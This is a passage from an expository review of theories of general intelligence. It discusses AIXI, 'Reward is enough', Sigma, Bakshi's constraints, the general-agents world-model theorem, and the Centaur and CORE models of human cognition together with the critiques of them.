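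The theorem holds for any way of turning past experience into memory, so it supports memory as a necessary function but not any particular mechanism for it. A single yes-or-no value for the left drawer would be enough, without any record of Monday. The theorem also covers the text file if we count it as part of the robot. If we count it as part of the surroundings, a robot that reads it is no longer looking at identical situations.

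Bakshi would not give the robot with the text file full credit, because in Bakshi's view notes attached to a fixed system are not a model of the world that the system itself revises as evidence comes in. The difference is real, but Bakshi does not show that there are tasks no system that keeps notes can do, which is what it would take to make such a model a requirement.

The choice of mechanism can still matter. Early Soar could learn facts with chunking and search, without a separate memory for them. According to Rosenbloom, however, Soar had to interrupt whatever else it was doing to learn this way. Laird later added modules that store facts while Soar does other work. A system may therefore manage without a mechanism when it has one thing to do, but need that mechanism when it has to do several things at once.

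### AIXI

The most famous argument for a very short list is mathematical. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an ideal agent, AIXI, that only predicts and chooses. He argues that nearly all aspects of intelligence, such as creativity, learning and language, come down to maximising some measure of success. An agent that could maximise any reward in any environment would therefore have them all.

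If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, finding the best actions would be a matter of calculation. AIXI does not know this, so it considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Each one starts with the weight 2^(−*K*) that Legg and Hutter later used to measure intelligence, so environments that a shorter program can describe count for more. On each turn, AIXI does the following:

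1. It multiplies each environment's starting weight by the probability that this environment would have produced everything observed so far.
2. For each possible plan, it works out the total reward to expect in every environment, and averages these totals using the new weights.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full formula, which is longer because each plan has to allow for what the agent will learn along the way.

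Suppose an agent has a red button and a blue button, and has pressed red three times and won a coin each time. To keep the example small, imagine that only three environments are possible:

| Environment | *K* | Starting weight | Probability of three wins | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red always pays and blue never does | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.250 | 84% |
| Each button pays half the time, at random | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.016 | 5% |
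| Red pays three times, then only blue pays | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.031 | 11% |

The chance that pressing red wins next is about 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 87%, so the agent presses red. If it wins nothing, the first environment's weight drops to zero. The third environment now has 80% of the total weight, and the agent switches to blue.

This is a short recipe for learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes of any, averaged over all computable environments, and that AIXI is by definition the upper limit of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Hutter claims there are strong arguments for calling AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

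### Why nobody can run it

No computer can run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many environments and no program can compute *K* for all of them. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require testing shorter candidates, but some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do.

Hutter described AIXI in 2003 as "only asymptotically computable", which suggests that a program could approach the right answer by running longer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that this is impossible for AIXI in its usual form but possible for a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one. A program for that version can keep revising its choice and will eventually settle on a good one, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

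Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and allows each one *t* steps per turn, so each turn takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. With a limit of 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run one step of each.

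AIXI shows that, with unlimited computing power, two mechanisms would be enough to get the highest possible score on one measure of intelligence. It also weakens the idea that every general intelligence has the same long list of mechanisms, because any mechanism beyond these two is justified only if it saves time or memory. Goertzel gives a similar reason for wanting several kinds of memory. But no real mind has unlimited computing power, so AIXI does not show that two mechanisms are enough to build one.

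AIXItl also implicitly includes a longer list of mechanisms, because the programs it searches through include any design for a mind that fits within *l* bits, with whatever memories and learning rules that design has. If a program with an event memory worked best, AIXItl would in effect use one. Hutter's theory doesn't name such mechanisms because it leaves the search to find them.

Another problem is that AIXI does not treat itself as part of the world. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. A robot can run out of power or fall downstairs, so it has to account for what the environment can do to it. AIXI also has trouble with other AIXI agents, because it considers only environments that a program could describe, and no program can describe an environment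 that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a wider class of environments for agents that have to deal with others like themselves. A comprehensive architecture may need some way to represent itself, which AIXI's short definition lacks.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, David Silver and colleagues (2021) made a similar proposal for agents that people could build. They suggested that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving one purpose, maximising reward. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, control its limbs, plan where to hide food and remember the hiding places. They concluded that engineers may not have to design each of these abilities separately. An agent that is good enough at learning by trial and error, in a rich enough environment, would develop them because they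 increase its reward.

"Reward Is Enough" does not guarantee that maximising reward would produce general intelligence in a reasonable time. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution gave animals brains with many specialised parts. A single pressure can therefore produce a long list of mechanisms, so even if reward is enough to create a mind, that mind may not be simple.

In a 2022 reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to reducing all of an agent's aims to a single reward number. A squirrel has to balance food against danger, and the right balance changes when a hawk appears. They argued that an agent with a separate score for each aim can adjust its priorities more easily, and that a single score makes unsafe behaviour more likely. If they are right, the reward mechanism needs more structure, but the list of mechanisms does not necessarily get much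 longer.

The proposal also explains little. It gives a reason for squirrels to remember where they hid their nuts, but doesn't explain how they do it. Newell wanted a theory that would predict which hiding places a squirrel forgets.

### Functional elegance in Sigma

Rosenbloom tried to keep the list short while still explaining the mechanisms. In Sigma, the architecture he built after Soar, he aimed for functional elegance, his term for getting a wide range of abilities from combinations of a few very general mechanisms. Soar's universal weak method was an early example.

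Sigma is built on factor graphs, which break one large calculation into many small ones. Suppose a robot has to relate rooms, objects and colours, with 100 possibilities for each. A table of every combination would have 1,000,000 entries. If an object's colour doesn't depend on the room it is in, two tables, one for rooms and objects and one for objects and colours, are enough, and together they have 20,000 entries. To answer a question such as "what colour is the thing in the kitchen?", a standard procedure passes partial results between the tables.

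Rosenbloom built Sigma's cognitive architecture on an extended version of this method, so one kind of calculation can do the work of several separate modules. The method directly supports generalizing from examples. Sigma can also learn from rewards, but only when a programmer adds suitable content, so this ability comes partly from the architecture and partly from that content.

In his memoir, Rosenbloom describes the limits of this approach. He tried for years to add chunking to Sigma without finding a satisfactory way to do it. He had earlier given up on extending Soar because he could not find a way to make progress while keeping it simple and elegant. Laird continued developing Soar by dropping the rule that it should have at most one module for each major ability. This is the experience of only two people, but both spent decades trying to keep the list of mechanisms short, and neither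 found a short list that covered everything.

### Twenty-three constraints

Bakshi makes the case for a long list, and a much broader one than any architecture has. Bakshi looks for properties that a general intelligence would need, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. A property stays on the list only if any general intelligence would need it, no other entry covers it, it belongs to its own level of description, and at least two independent fields support it. Thirty candidates became 23. They include emotion, curiosity and a sense of oneself, and Bakshi examines six in detail:

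- **symbol grounding**, or a connection between words and the things they refer to
- **causal reasoning**, such as knowing that a falling barometer goes with a storm but pushing down its needle will not cause one
- **embodiment**, or having concepts shaped by a body
- **cultural transmission**, or taking part in passing on and extending what earlier generations knew
- **institutional intelligence**, or taking part in rule-governed bodies such as courts
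- **incentive compatibility**, or coping with others who have their own aims and private information

Bakshi's main claim is that none of these reduces to another, so progress on one does not bring progress on the rest. A system could connect every word to the right object and still know only which things occur together, not what would happen if somebody intervened. Likewise, a robot with an ideal body could live its whole life outside any culture.

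These examples show convincingly that the properties are independent, but not that they are necessary. Swimming and sewing are also independent skills, and a general intelligence may need neither. Bakshi has to show separately that each property is necessary, and this is the weakest part of the case. Humans are the only known general intelligence, as Bakshi acknowledges. The argument for necessity is stronger for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment or social intelligence. In the case of cultural transmission, small isolated populations have lost technologies that their ancestors had, which is good evidence that a people's knowledge depends on its network of teachers and learners. But this does not rule out a single agent learning whatever it wanted from a library.

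The argument for irreducibility also makes a shared list of mechanisms less likely. Bakshi takes this argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that the same higher-level thing can take many physical forms. Money, for example, can be coins, banknotes or numbers in a bank's computer, so physics has no single description of it. If causal reasoning is like money, many different mechanisms could produce it. A list of 23 properties would then be a list of functions, and it would not show how many mechanisms a mind has.

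Bakshi deserves credit for stating in advance what would count against the theory. For example, Bakshi predicts that progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning, and would abandon this prediction if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within a year. But developers with more data and computing power tend to improve on most tests at once, which could produce a high correlation even between unrelated abilities. Bakshi is aware that shared training data confuses such comparisons. A low correlation would not help much either, since it would not show that a general intelligence needs both abilities.

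### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a much narrower claim than Bakshi's, but proves it. Under certain assumptions, if an agent is good at a wide range of goals, its choices in response to the right questions are enough to reconstruct a world model, which the paper defines as a set of accurate estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it.

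Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, but the experimenter does not know this figure. The experimenter has the robot press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it achieves its goal when the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it achieves its goal when the door opens more than *k* times. The robot's choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

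| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best choice changes between 6 and 7, so the experimenter concludes that the door opens about seven times in ten. By repeating this for every action and outcome, the experimenter can recover a model of the whole environment from the robot's choices alone. A less capable robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the estimate less precise.

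The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two possible actions.
- What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment, and there is no randomness in its choices.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, including a choice between such goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

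The last condition is the requirement of generality. Here *δ* is the agent's failure rate compared with an ideal agent, and *n* must be greater than 1. If *p* is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered estimate is then at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For the sticky door, with *p* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps. The bound falls to 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001. For goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.07 even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect at its goals without anyone being able to learn anything about the probabilities from its choices.

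Some of the assumptions are clearly false in everyday life, where nobody can make a broken vase whole again and people see only a small part of their surroundings. Later work has relaxed several conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything, although for random choices the proof requires *δ* to be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires the agent to do well on average rather than on every goal. Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

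The result concerns what a capable agent knows, not how its designers built it. The proof applies to any architecture that meets the conditions, and it does not require a separate module for the model or show that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues write that the agent must have "learned" its model, but the proof would apply equally if a designer had built the knowledge in. In Rosenbloom's terms, the world model can be variable content. The architecture must be able to hold the model and, if the knowledge is not innate, to learn it, but the proof does not specify how.

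The proof is therefore compatible with Silver and colleagues' view. If reward makes an agent good at many long tasks, the agent will end up with a world model even if nobody planned for one. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how a trained system can do things it was not trained to do.

One of Bakshi's constraints also has some mathematical support. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. For example, if two things always change together, an agent in an unchanged environment can use one to predict the other without knowing which causes which. It needs to know the causal direction once something can interfere with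 one of them alone.

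## Do large language models amount to a comprehensive theory of mind?

A large language model's fixed design amounts to a few equations. Almost everything else is variable content that comes from training, including its facts, its skills and any model of the world it has. Rosenbloom therefore compared such models with cognitive architectures twice, first as bare architectures and then as complete systems. Cognitive architectures did better in the first comparison because they have more of the mechanisms that general intelligence needs, while generative systems did better in the second because they handle a far wider range of problems. Neither kind of theory is comprehensive by his definition, since a comprehensive system needs a comprehensive architecture and nobody has one yet.

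### Rosenbloom's comparison

Several of his other criteria reverse in the same way:

| Criterion | Better architecture | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness (coherent, general principles) | Generative | Cognitive |
| Clarity | Generative | Cognitive |
| Completeness | Cognitive | Generative |
| Power | Cognitive | Generative |
| Comprehensiveness | Cognitive | Generative |

The equations of a transformer, the network design behind most large language models, can be written briefly, whereas Soar takes a long description or a lot of code. Once the content is included, however, Soar is clearer, because people can read its rules but not a network's parameters. Rosenbloom suspects that this lack of readable principles contributes to hallucinations, the false statements in a model's output that look like facts.

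He also suspects that generative architectures are simple partly because they leave things out. His verdict on cognitive architectures needs a similar caveat. These architectures can learn while in use, but people still write much of their content by hand, which he takes as a sign that the learning is incomplete. An architecture can have a learning mechanism that would never acquire what an ordinary adult knows, so counting mechanisms probably makes the older programmes look better than they are.

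### Deliberate reasoning

Rosenbloom named two main gaps in generative architectures. They do not learn while in use, and they lack the deliberate, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2. He granted that two techniques had added limited forms of System 2 thinking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer, and chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps.

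Training has since narrowed this gap considerably. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word it produces, so a hard question with a one-word answer gets no more work than an easy one. Writing out the steps removes that limit. To multiply 17 by 638, a model can write 10 × 638 = 6,380, then 7 × 638 = 4,466, and then add the two to get 10,846. Each line becomes part of the input for the next. Developers of "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek-R1, have a language model attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, then adjust its parameters to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way break problems into parts, check results and abandon approaches that fail.

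A language model can use the same equations for fast and slow thinking. When Soar reaches an impasse, its architecture creates a subgoal. A reasoning model, by contrast, starts to check its work because training has made checking a likely continuation at that point, so the habit is learned content rather than part of the fixed architecture. This is evidence that deliberate thinking does not need its own mechanism, and it fits the Common Model, in which the same components produce fast and slow thinking.

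Current models can do substantial multi-step work in psychological research. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, a paper on the Centaur model, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) converted 160 experiments into plain text by hand. For *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) gave this kind of work to AI agents, language models that carry out a series of steps with software tools. A DeepSeek model wrote the transcripts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked them. Agents also wrote a program to simulate each experiment and another to test its main findings. To guard against faulty programs, Binz and Schulz kept only the findings that the same analysis reproduced in the original human data.

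Large language models have made less progress in reflecting on their own thinking. A model can reread and criticise the steps it has written because they are part of its input, but the calculation that produced each word leaves no such record. ACT-R has a similar limit, since its rules cannot respond to the activation of a fact.

### Learning while in use

By contrast, the usual remedy for the lack of online learning is software around the model. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, distinguish the process that created a language model, which involves learning on an enormous scale, from the finished model, whose parameters are frozen. What a user tells the finished model affects its answers only while that text remains in the input.

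Developers work around this with a program that saves notes to a file and puts the relevant ones back into the input, much as the household robot used a text file to keep track of Ana's key. An assistant built this way remembers things from one conversation to the next, although its parameters don't change.

A note can hold a procedure as well as a fact, but the model has to find and read the note each time, whereas a Soar chunk fires automatically. Software of this kind therefore gives the model lasting memory but does not make its procedures automatic through practice.

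Whether the gap has closed depends on what counts as part of the architecture. A search program that works the same way in every conversation is a fixed mechanism, so it belongs to the architecture of the assistant, though not to that of the language model inside it. The assistant's architecture then has a working memory (the input), a long-term store (the files) and a mechanism that selects the next action (the network), and it begins to resemble the Common Model. This suggests that engineers building capable systems encounter some of the functional needs that Newell's successors identified, even when they have no interest in psychology.

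### Centaur

Centaur is a more direct attempt to bring language models into the theory of the human mind. Binz and colleagues quote Newell's call for unified theories, and argue that an important step towards one is to build a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each participant's session is written out as text, including the instructions, the events of each trial and the person's choices. A line might record that the participant pressed L and got 84 points.

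Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model with 70 billion parameters. Training kept all of these fixed and adjusted a small set of additional numbers. The method treats the model as a collection of large tables and learns a correction to each one. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, but a correction made by multiplying a 1,000 × 8 table by an 8 × 1,000 table needs only 16,000. Centaur's additions came to 0.15% of the original parameters. Training rewarded correct predictions only for people's choices, not for the rest of the text, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

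### How well Centaur predicts people

The main measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and 0.5 scores 0.69. The scores are averaged over all choices, and a lower average is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
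| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Its score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the choices people actually made a probability of about 64%. Fourteen established models, each specialised for a particular kind of task, typically gave those choices about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

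The second test used the two-step task, a well-known experiment in which a participant first picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure drift during the game. If a rocket makes a rare trip to the other planet and the participant finds treasure there, someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the same rocket again, while someone who thinks about how the rockets work will switch, because the other rocket usually goes to that planet. Centaur was trained on the rocket version but not on a version about magic carpets, yet it predicted people's choices in the carpet version better than a model designed for the task.

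The third test was a game with three options. The training data included games with two options and games with more than three, but none with three. Random guessing would score 1.10, so the specialised model, with parameters taken from a two-option game, was only a little better than chance. The last test was logical reasoning, a field that Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data, with questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur did better than Llama, but that is only weak evidence in its favour. If the questions kept the exam's usual five answers, random guessing would score 1.61.

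Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur with its own choices fed back as input. In a game that involved exploring two options, its simulated players earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In the two-step task, some simulated players repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned, and some mixed the two, as people do. Binz and colleagues concluded that Centaur had won the equivalent of 16 cognitive decathlons, the contest proposed in 1992 for comparing general systems.

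Centaur's results on new tasks are impressive, but the comparison favoured it over the specialised models. Each specialised model used a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input included everything the same person had done so far. It could therefore detect that someone was unusually cautious or tended to alternate. Some of its advantage probably comes from this information rather than from a better account of how people decide.

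### Digits and milliseconds

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues welcomed the data set but objected that Centaur had not faced severe tests and that the most basic limits of human cognition do not apply to it. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a *Science* news report reproduced by Kritik Bakis, the group found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, they could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

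These results are easy to understand because the digits are in Centaur's input, and a transformer can copy them as easily as it can copy a sentence. Nothing in its design corresponds to the limit on short-term memory that Simon calculated. Its "reaction time" is a number it outputs, and no process inside it takes that long.

Telling a model to respond in one millisecond is a slightly unfair test, since a person given that instruction can only fail, and a text response cannot fail in that way. The digit-recall result is a better objection. Remembering a list is one of the oldest tasks in psychology, and a model that can simulate people in any experiment written in plain language should have got it roughly right.

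Orr and colleagues raise a related problem with the data. Centaur was given a written version of each experiment, while the original participants often saw pictures or had to respond within a time limit. In one of the experiments, the go/no-go task, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another. Holding back is hard for people because they have to do it quickly, and the transcript removes that time pressure. Nobody had tested whether people behave the same way when given the written versions.

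### Wrong instructions

Another group asked whether Centaur uses the description of the task at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, had already reported that it still did much better than specialised models after the removal of crucial information from the instructions. But the model might have worked out the task from what was left. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University therefore went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and changed the input in three ways:

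- They removed the instructions and kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or false ones. When it had only the choices, it did better on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

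If a person repeats their previous choice on 80% of trials, a program can use that habit to predict their choices without any information about the task. With two options, its average negative log-likelihood will be 0.50, well below the 0.69 from random guessing (lower is better). Such habits are real, but they explain little about how people solve a particular problem.

If the record shows a participant repeatedly choosing other letters, that is good evidence that the participant is not following the false instruction to choose J, so a program built to predict the next choice should discount the instruction. The result does show that Centaur continues a record of behaviour instead of carrying out a task, but Binz and colleagues trained it to do this.

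Centaur also did significantly better with the true instructions than under any of the three changes, so it does use the instructions. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who worked on neither study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the test did not refute the broader programme but did "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's makers had not replied to Live Science's questions by publication.

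### Models that never trained on the task

If Centaur's success came from capturing human cognition, a system without its special training should do much worse. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested this on the two-step task in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They used five general language models that had never trained on Psych-101. A retrieval program gave each model information about how the task and its rewards worked, and each model then predicted 300 decisions. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a model is like a human.

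| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with retrieval | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, with retrieval | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with retrieval | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Specialised model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, without retrieval | 0.63 |

The gap between Centaur and the best of the five models was not statistically significant, but the gaps to the other four were. Da Pelo and colleagues call the comparison approximate. They could not read the five models' probabilities directly, as one can with Centaur, so they asked each model the same question 150 times and counted the answers. They also had to estimate how much Centaur's scores varied. The fit also depended heavily on the retrieved information. When they removed the current trial's reward from it, two models' scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of a coin toss.

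The experiment shows that, at least on this task, the right information in the input can do much of what Centaur's training did, though it doesn't show that any language model can predict people's behaviour without help. A good fit to behaviour is therefore poor evidence of anything special about Centaur's internal workings.

Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur for its resemblance to accounts of how people do the task, in which people learn a little from each outcome, use what they know about the rockets to plan, and hold only a few things in mind at once. Centaur's parameters do not change during the game, it has no explicit calculation of where each rocket will lead, and its memory has no comparable limit. It met only the requirement to keep information available between a choice and its result. They gave it 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance on this task and 0.17 for structural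 resemblance. The second score reflects their choice of requirements as much as it reflects Centaur, because they took the requirements and weights from one family of theories about learning.

They make a stronger point about response times. Binz and colleagues used Hick's law, according to which people take longer when a choice is more uncertain, to turn Centaur's probabilities into predicted times. The predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, against 77% for the specialised models. But they depended only on how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, so the good fit to times mostly repeats the good fit to choices and gives no information about how long any process in Centaur takes.

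### Is prediction enough?

Some psychologists would be satisfied with a model that predicted everything. Popov (2023) proposed that nobody should be convinced by a theory of memory until it makes precise predictions for individual people in any new memory task without refitting its parameters. Most existing theories fail badly by that standard, and a model that predicts the behavior of new people in new experiments is at least progress. A very broad model also faces the kind of test Newell wanted, because one set of parameters has to fit everything at once.

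The opposing view is that a theory must specify what goes on inside the mind. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". Their group includes Lebiere, Ritter and Stocco, who have worked on ACT-R or the Common Model for years, so they are also defending a rival programme. Their best argument is that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed, but Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories as readily as real people if trained on their data. Taatgen made the same complaint about architectures that can compute anything, but ACT-R's activation equation does rule out this case.

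They add that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. This is less damaging than it sounds, because nearly all those parameters were fixed after Llama's earlier training on text. That leaves roughly ten adjustable numbers per choice, and the tests on new participants guard against plain memorisation.

Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of Newell's criteria. Orr and colleagues reassessed the finished model and gave it a clear or qualified "yes" on three of the twelve criteria (vast knowledge, robust behaviour and language). They gave it a "no", a "maybe" or no verdict on the others. They failed it on flexibility because its parameters are frozen.

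In a second paper by much the same group, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur is not even general. They imagine a demon that can completely describe any task, including the procedure the agent uses to do it. For Centaur, the description is always to take a text and produce the next piece. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of the 160 experiments and finds the two tasks in every pair identical. In their account, Centaur reads a story about somebody in an experiment and guesses how it continues.

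The same demon could criticize Soar just as severely, though, because Soar's procedure is always to fire the matching rules and select an operator. Orr and colleagues could answer that the rules for baseball and subtraction differ, so the procedures differ too. But different inputs may also trigger different calculations in Centaur's network. The argument works only if we describe Centaur by its architecture and Soar by its content.

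In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) take a more moderate view of similar models in brain science. They argue that predictive success alone does not guarantee understanding, and that researchers now have to link the models' calculations to mechanisms in the brain. Musslick (2025) cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a simulator that transformed a science. A reliable simulated participant could be just as useful for trying out experiments, whether or not it explained anything.

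Newell loosely defined a theory as knowledge that people can get answers from. Researchers can get good answers from Centaur about what people will choose, but almost none about why, so it covers much of one kind of phenomenon. Its recall of 256 digits is a problem whether a theory must explain behavior or only predict it, because Centaur's prediction was also wrong there, and it was wrong because Centaur lacks a mechanism that limits human memory.

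A further difficulty is that capable language models need not be good models of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101 with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. It reports that the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, make models less like human participants. Developers may therefore need to train models differently depending on whether they want a theory of general intelligence or a theory of the human mind.

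### From prediction to explanation

Binz and colleagues never claimed that Centaur was a finished theory. At the end of their paper, they say they hope researchers will translate it into one, and they include an example of how.

In the chosen experiment, people compare two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break a tie. A model built on this rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule left some of people's choices unexplained.

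Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the two least reliable experts like product B. The rule always gives B, by two votes to one, while a strategy that trusts the best expert gives A. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which rates A and B almost equally in this case. The new model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy to interpret.

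This is the most persuasive answer to the critics, though it predates most of their criticism. Centaur did not provide an explanation, but it showed where one was missing. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) recommends using smaller models of this kind in the same way, as a ceiling that reveals where a theory falls short. It also observes that such models are general because they commit to no mechanism.

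That last remark suggests a trade-off, but Binz and Schulz have since produced evidence against it. Their model, CORE, has 452,608 parameters, more than 100,000 times fewer than Centaur. They do not present it as a reply to Centaur's critics, but it partly answers the complaint about mechanisms because it combines a few established psychological principles: associative memory, learning from prediction errors, forgetting, sensitivity to context, and several layers of features that range from simple to abstract.

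In each layer, the existing memory fades a little, and the model then stores only the part of the new input that the memory had not predicted. Reduced to a single number, the rule is

new memory = *α* × old memory + *β* × (input − *α* × old memory)

where *α* is how much survives forgetting and *β* is the learning rate. If the old value is 0.5, the input is 1, *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.2, the new value is 0.45 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.56. CORE calculates *α* and *β* afresh at every step from the current input.

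Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments and tested it on nearly 600,000 others. Its negative log-likelihood works out to 0.44 per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur. The comparison probably favors CORE, which was trained on these experiments, whereas Centaur was trained on the earlier collection. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary transformer of similar design, which scored 0.55.

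They also simulated experiments, and CORE's choices reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original researchers had reported. CORE reproduced only 22 with one layer instead of six, and 42 without forgetting. These comparisons show what each principle contributes, which is the sort of evidence that critics found lacking in Centaur.

CORE had 17 failures and did worst on language and social judgement, probably because its only input has been transcripts of experiments, so it lacks everyday knowledge. It also missed some effects that depend on planning, for which it has no mechanism. Its memory starts empty in every session, and Binz and Schulz had no data on how people remember things over weeks. They say its principles are interpretable but concede that its calculations are not, because training determines how it computes the learning rates and much else. They describe it as an intermediate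 step between classical models and black boxes.

### Language models inside cognitive architectures

Rosenbloom's comparison suggests combining the two kinds of theory, since each is strong where the other is weak. He regards a combination as one possible path to both a comprehensive architecture and a comprehensive system, and notes that cognitive systems with a generative component already come closer to the breadth of language models.

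One way to combine them leaves the cognitive architecture in control and uses the language model as a source of knowledge. Imagine a household robot that runs on Soar and has to put away the shopping:

1. The robot picks up a carton of milk. No rule proposes a place for it, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal.
2. In the subgoal, an operator sends a question to a language model, which answers "the refrigerator".
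3. Soar checks the answer against what it has stored about the kitchen. There is a refrigerator, and it has room.
4. The robot puts the milk away, and chunking turns the result into a new rule.
5. The next carton of milk triggers the rule, and the robot does not need to consult the language model.

Here the language model supplies common sense and Soar supplies deliberate control. The robot learns while in use, although the language model's parameters never change. The check in the third step matters because the language model may produce a false answer, which chunking would make permanent.

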